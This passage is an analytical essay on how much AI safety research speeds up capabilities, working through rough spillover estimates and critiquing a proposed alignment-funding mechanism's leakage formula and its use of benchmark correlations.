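Most of these disagreements would matter less if somebody knew how large the spillover is. The first commenter on the Altman transcript roughly estimated that if 10 percent of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. The commenter added that the same number of people joining capability research directly might speed it up by only about 3 percent, since researchers partly duplicate one another's work and progress also depends on computing power.

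Scaling this estimate down gives a figure for universities. Silva found that safety made up 6.4 percent of the papers at leading conferences in 2025. If safety has the same share of researchers, and half of safety researchers are at universities, university safety research speeds up AI by at most about 0.3 percent. Over ten years, that would bring powerful AI forward by less than two weeks. The half is a guess, and paper counts are a poor measure of researcher numbers because companies publish little of their work.

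Ngo's point about applications research could change the result considerably. If four fifths of machine learning papers are about narrow applications, safety researchers make up 32 percent of the rest. The estimate for universities then rises to about 1.6 percent, or two months in ten years. Which estimate is closer depends on whether the commenter's 10 percent referred to all AI researchers or only to those who affect general capabilities.

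Both figures are averages, and DPO shows that an average may be a poor guide to a single paper. Another participant thought that safety researchers produce an unusually large share of the best ideas, citing human feedback and H3. The first commenter replied that the field has plenty of clever ideas and has consistently underrated the simple strategy of training larger models. To the extent that people concerned about safety did speed up AI, they did it mostly by correcting that mistake, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. That was a deliberate attempt to advance capabilities, so it isn't spillover from safety research.

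The estimates also assume that others would soon have made the same advances. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, calls this a dangerous argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It quotes Christiano's view that accidental capability gains from safety research are a small part of all progress, and objects that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, so a valuable idea can go unused for some time.

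As an example, Altman said in his interview that the model behind ChatGPT had been available to outside developers for about ten months, and that he had expected one of them to turn it into a chatbot. Nobody did, so OpenAI built one itself. According to a commenter, however, OpenAI had long prohibited most interesting uses of chatbots, which weakens the example. The example also concerns a product, and researchers may be quicker than companies to try an obvious next step.

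According to one reader, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also argues that small increases make big differences to exponential growth. This is true of the level of capability but less so of the date at which AI reaches a given level. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every year. If a method raises it once by 1 percent, AI reaches every later level about five days early. If the method instead makes growth 1 percent faster for ten years, capability ends up 7 percent higher than it would have been, and AI reaches the original ten-year level 36 days early. Methods that speed up research, such as better tools, are therefore a greater concern than a single gain in efficiency.

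An advance that comes a year early will usually bring powerful AI forward by less than a year, because companies also need time to build data centres, train staff and develop products. Good results shorten these delays but do not remove them.

A better estimate would trace the advances that made frontier models more capable back to their sources. Nobody seems to have done this for safety research, or even to have counted how often capability papers build on safety papers. Counting citations would be a start, but a citation may be only a courtesy, and H3 credits an interpretability paper but took its basic design from elsewhere. Frontier developers also publish little about their methods, so the record would be incomplete.

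### A funding model with a critical correlation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* calculates how much spillover a funder could tolerate. Eduard Kapelko imagines an intermediary that helps AI companies share computing power and data, charges them a fee and spends the money on alignment research. The fund has to bring safety research up to a sufficient speed before the leading company's system becomes so valuable that the company releases it despite the danger.

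A share ρ of the money leaks into capabilities. If F is the amount the fund spends per year, then

yearly rise in the speed of safety research = α(1 − ρ)F

growth rate of the system's value = μ₀ + κρF

Here μ₀ is the growth rate without the fund, α is how much safety a unit of money buys, and κ is how much it speeds up capabilities when it leaks. In the simpler version of the model, the fund can win the race only if ρ is below a critical value:

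ρ_crit = τΓα / (τΓα + Lκ)

The factor τ is the time companies spend on safety research before a release, Γ measures how far the leading company is from releasing its system, and L measures how much safety is still missing. The fund can therefore tolerate more leakage if the release is far away or safety money is effective.

The spending it needs is

F > Lμ₀ / (τΓα(1 − ρ) − Lκρ)

If τΓα is 2 and Lκ is 3, then ρ_crit is 2/5, or 0.4. With no leakage, the denominator is 2. At ρ = 0.3, it falls to 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5, so the fund needs four times as much money. At ρ = 0.4, it is zero, and no amount of money is enough. More spending then only speeds up both sides of the race.

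When Kapelko calculates more carefully how safety accumulates over the years, even a small leak can cause a very large fund to fail. Quadrupling such a fund halves the time it needs but cuts the time available to about a quarter. This would be a strong argument that small spillovers matter, but it assumes that leaked money always speeds up capabilities in proportion to its amount. The commenter's estimate, in which 10 percent more capability researchers add only 3 percent to progress, assumes steeply diminishing returns. If leaked money also has steeply diminishing returns, the result for very large funds no longer follows.

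The bigger problem is how to estimate ρ, the share of a grant that ends up advancing capabilities. Kapelko proposes using the correlation between benchmark scores and general capability from Ren and colleagues' study. That study compares models and doesn't measure how any research project affected them, so a correlation of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80 percent of a grant advances capabilities. Correlations can also be negative, as with sycophancy at about −0.67. Under the formula, each dollar would then count as $1.67 of safety research and would also slow capabilities, whatever the grantee did with it.

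The model also needs a value for κ, the speed-up from leaked money. Kapelko suggests taking it from the average spillover per dollar of interpretability research in the study by Ren and colleagues, but they didn't estimate spillover per dollar for any kind of research.

Kapelko recognises that some projects will always leak, but he argues that the fund would still do no worse than today's funders, who don't measure leakage at all. That is too optimistic. A fund that relied on this correlation could pay for sycophancy research that has a large spillover and reject calibration research that has none, whereas today's funders have no formula that would lead them to make those choices.
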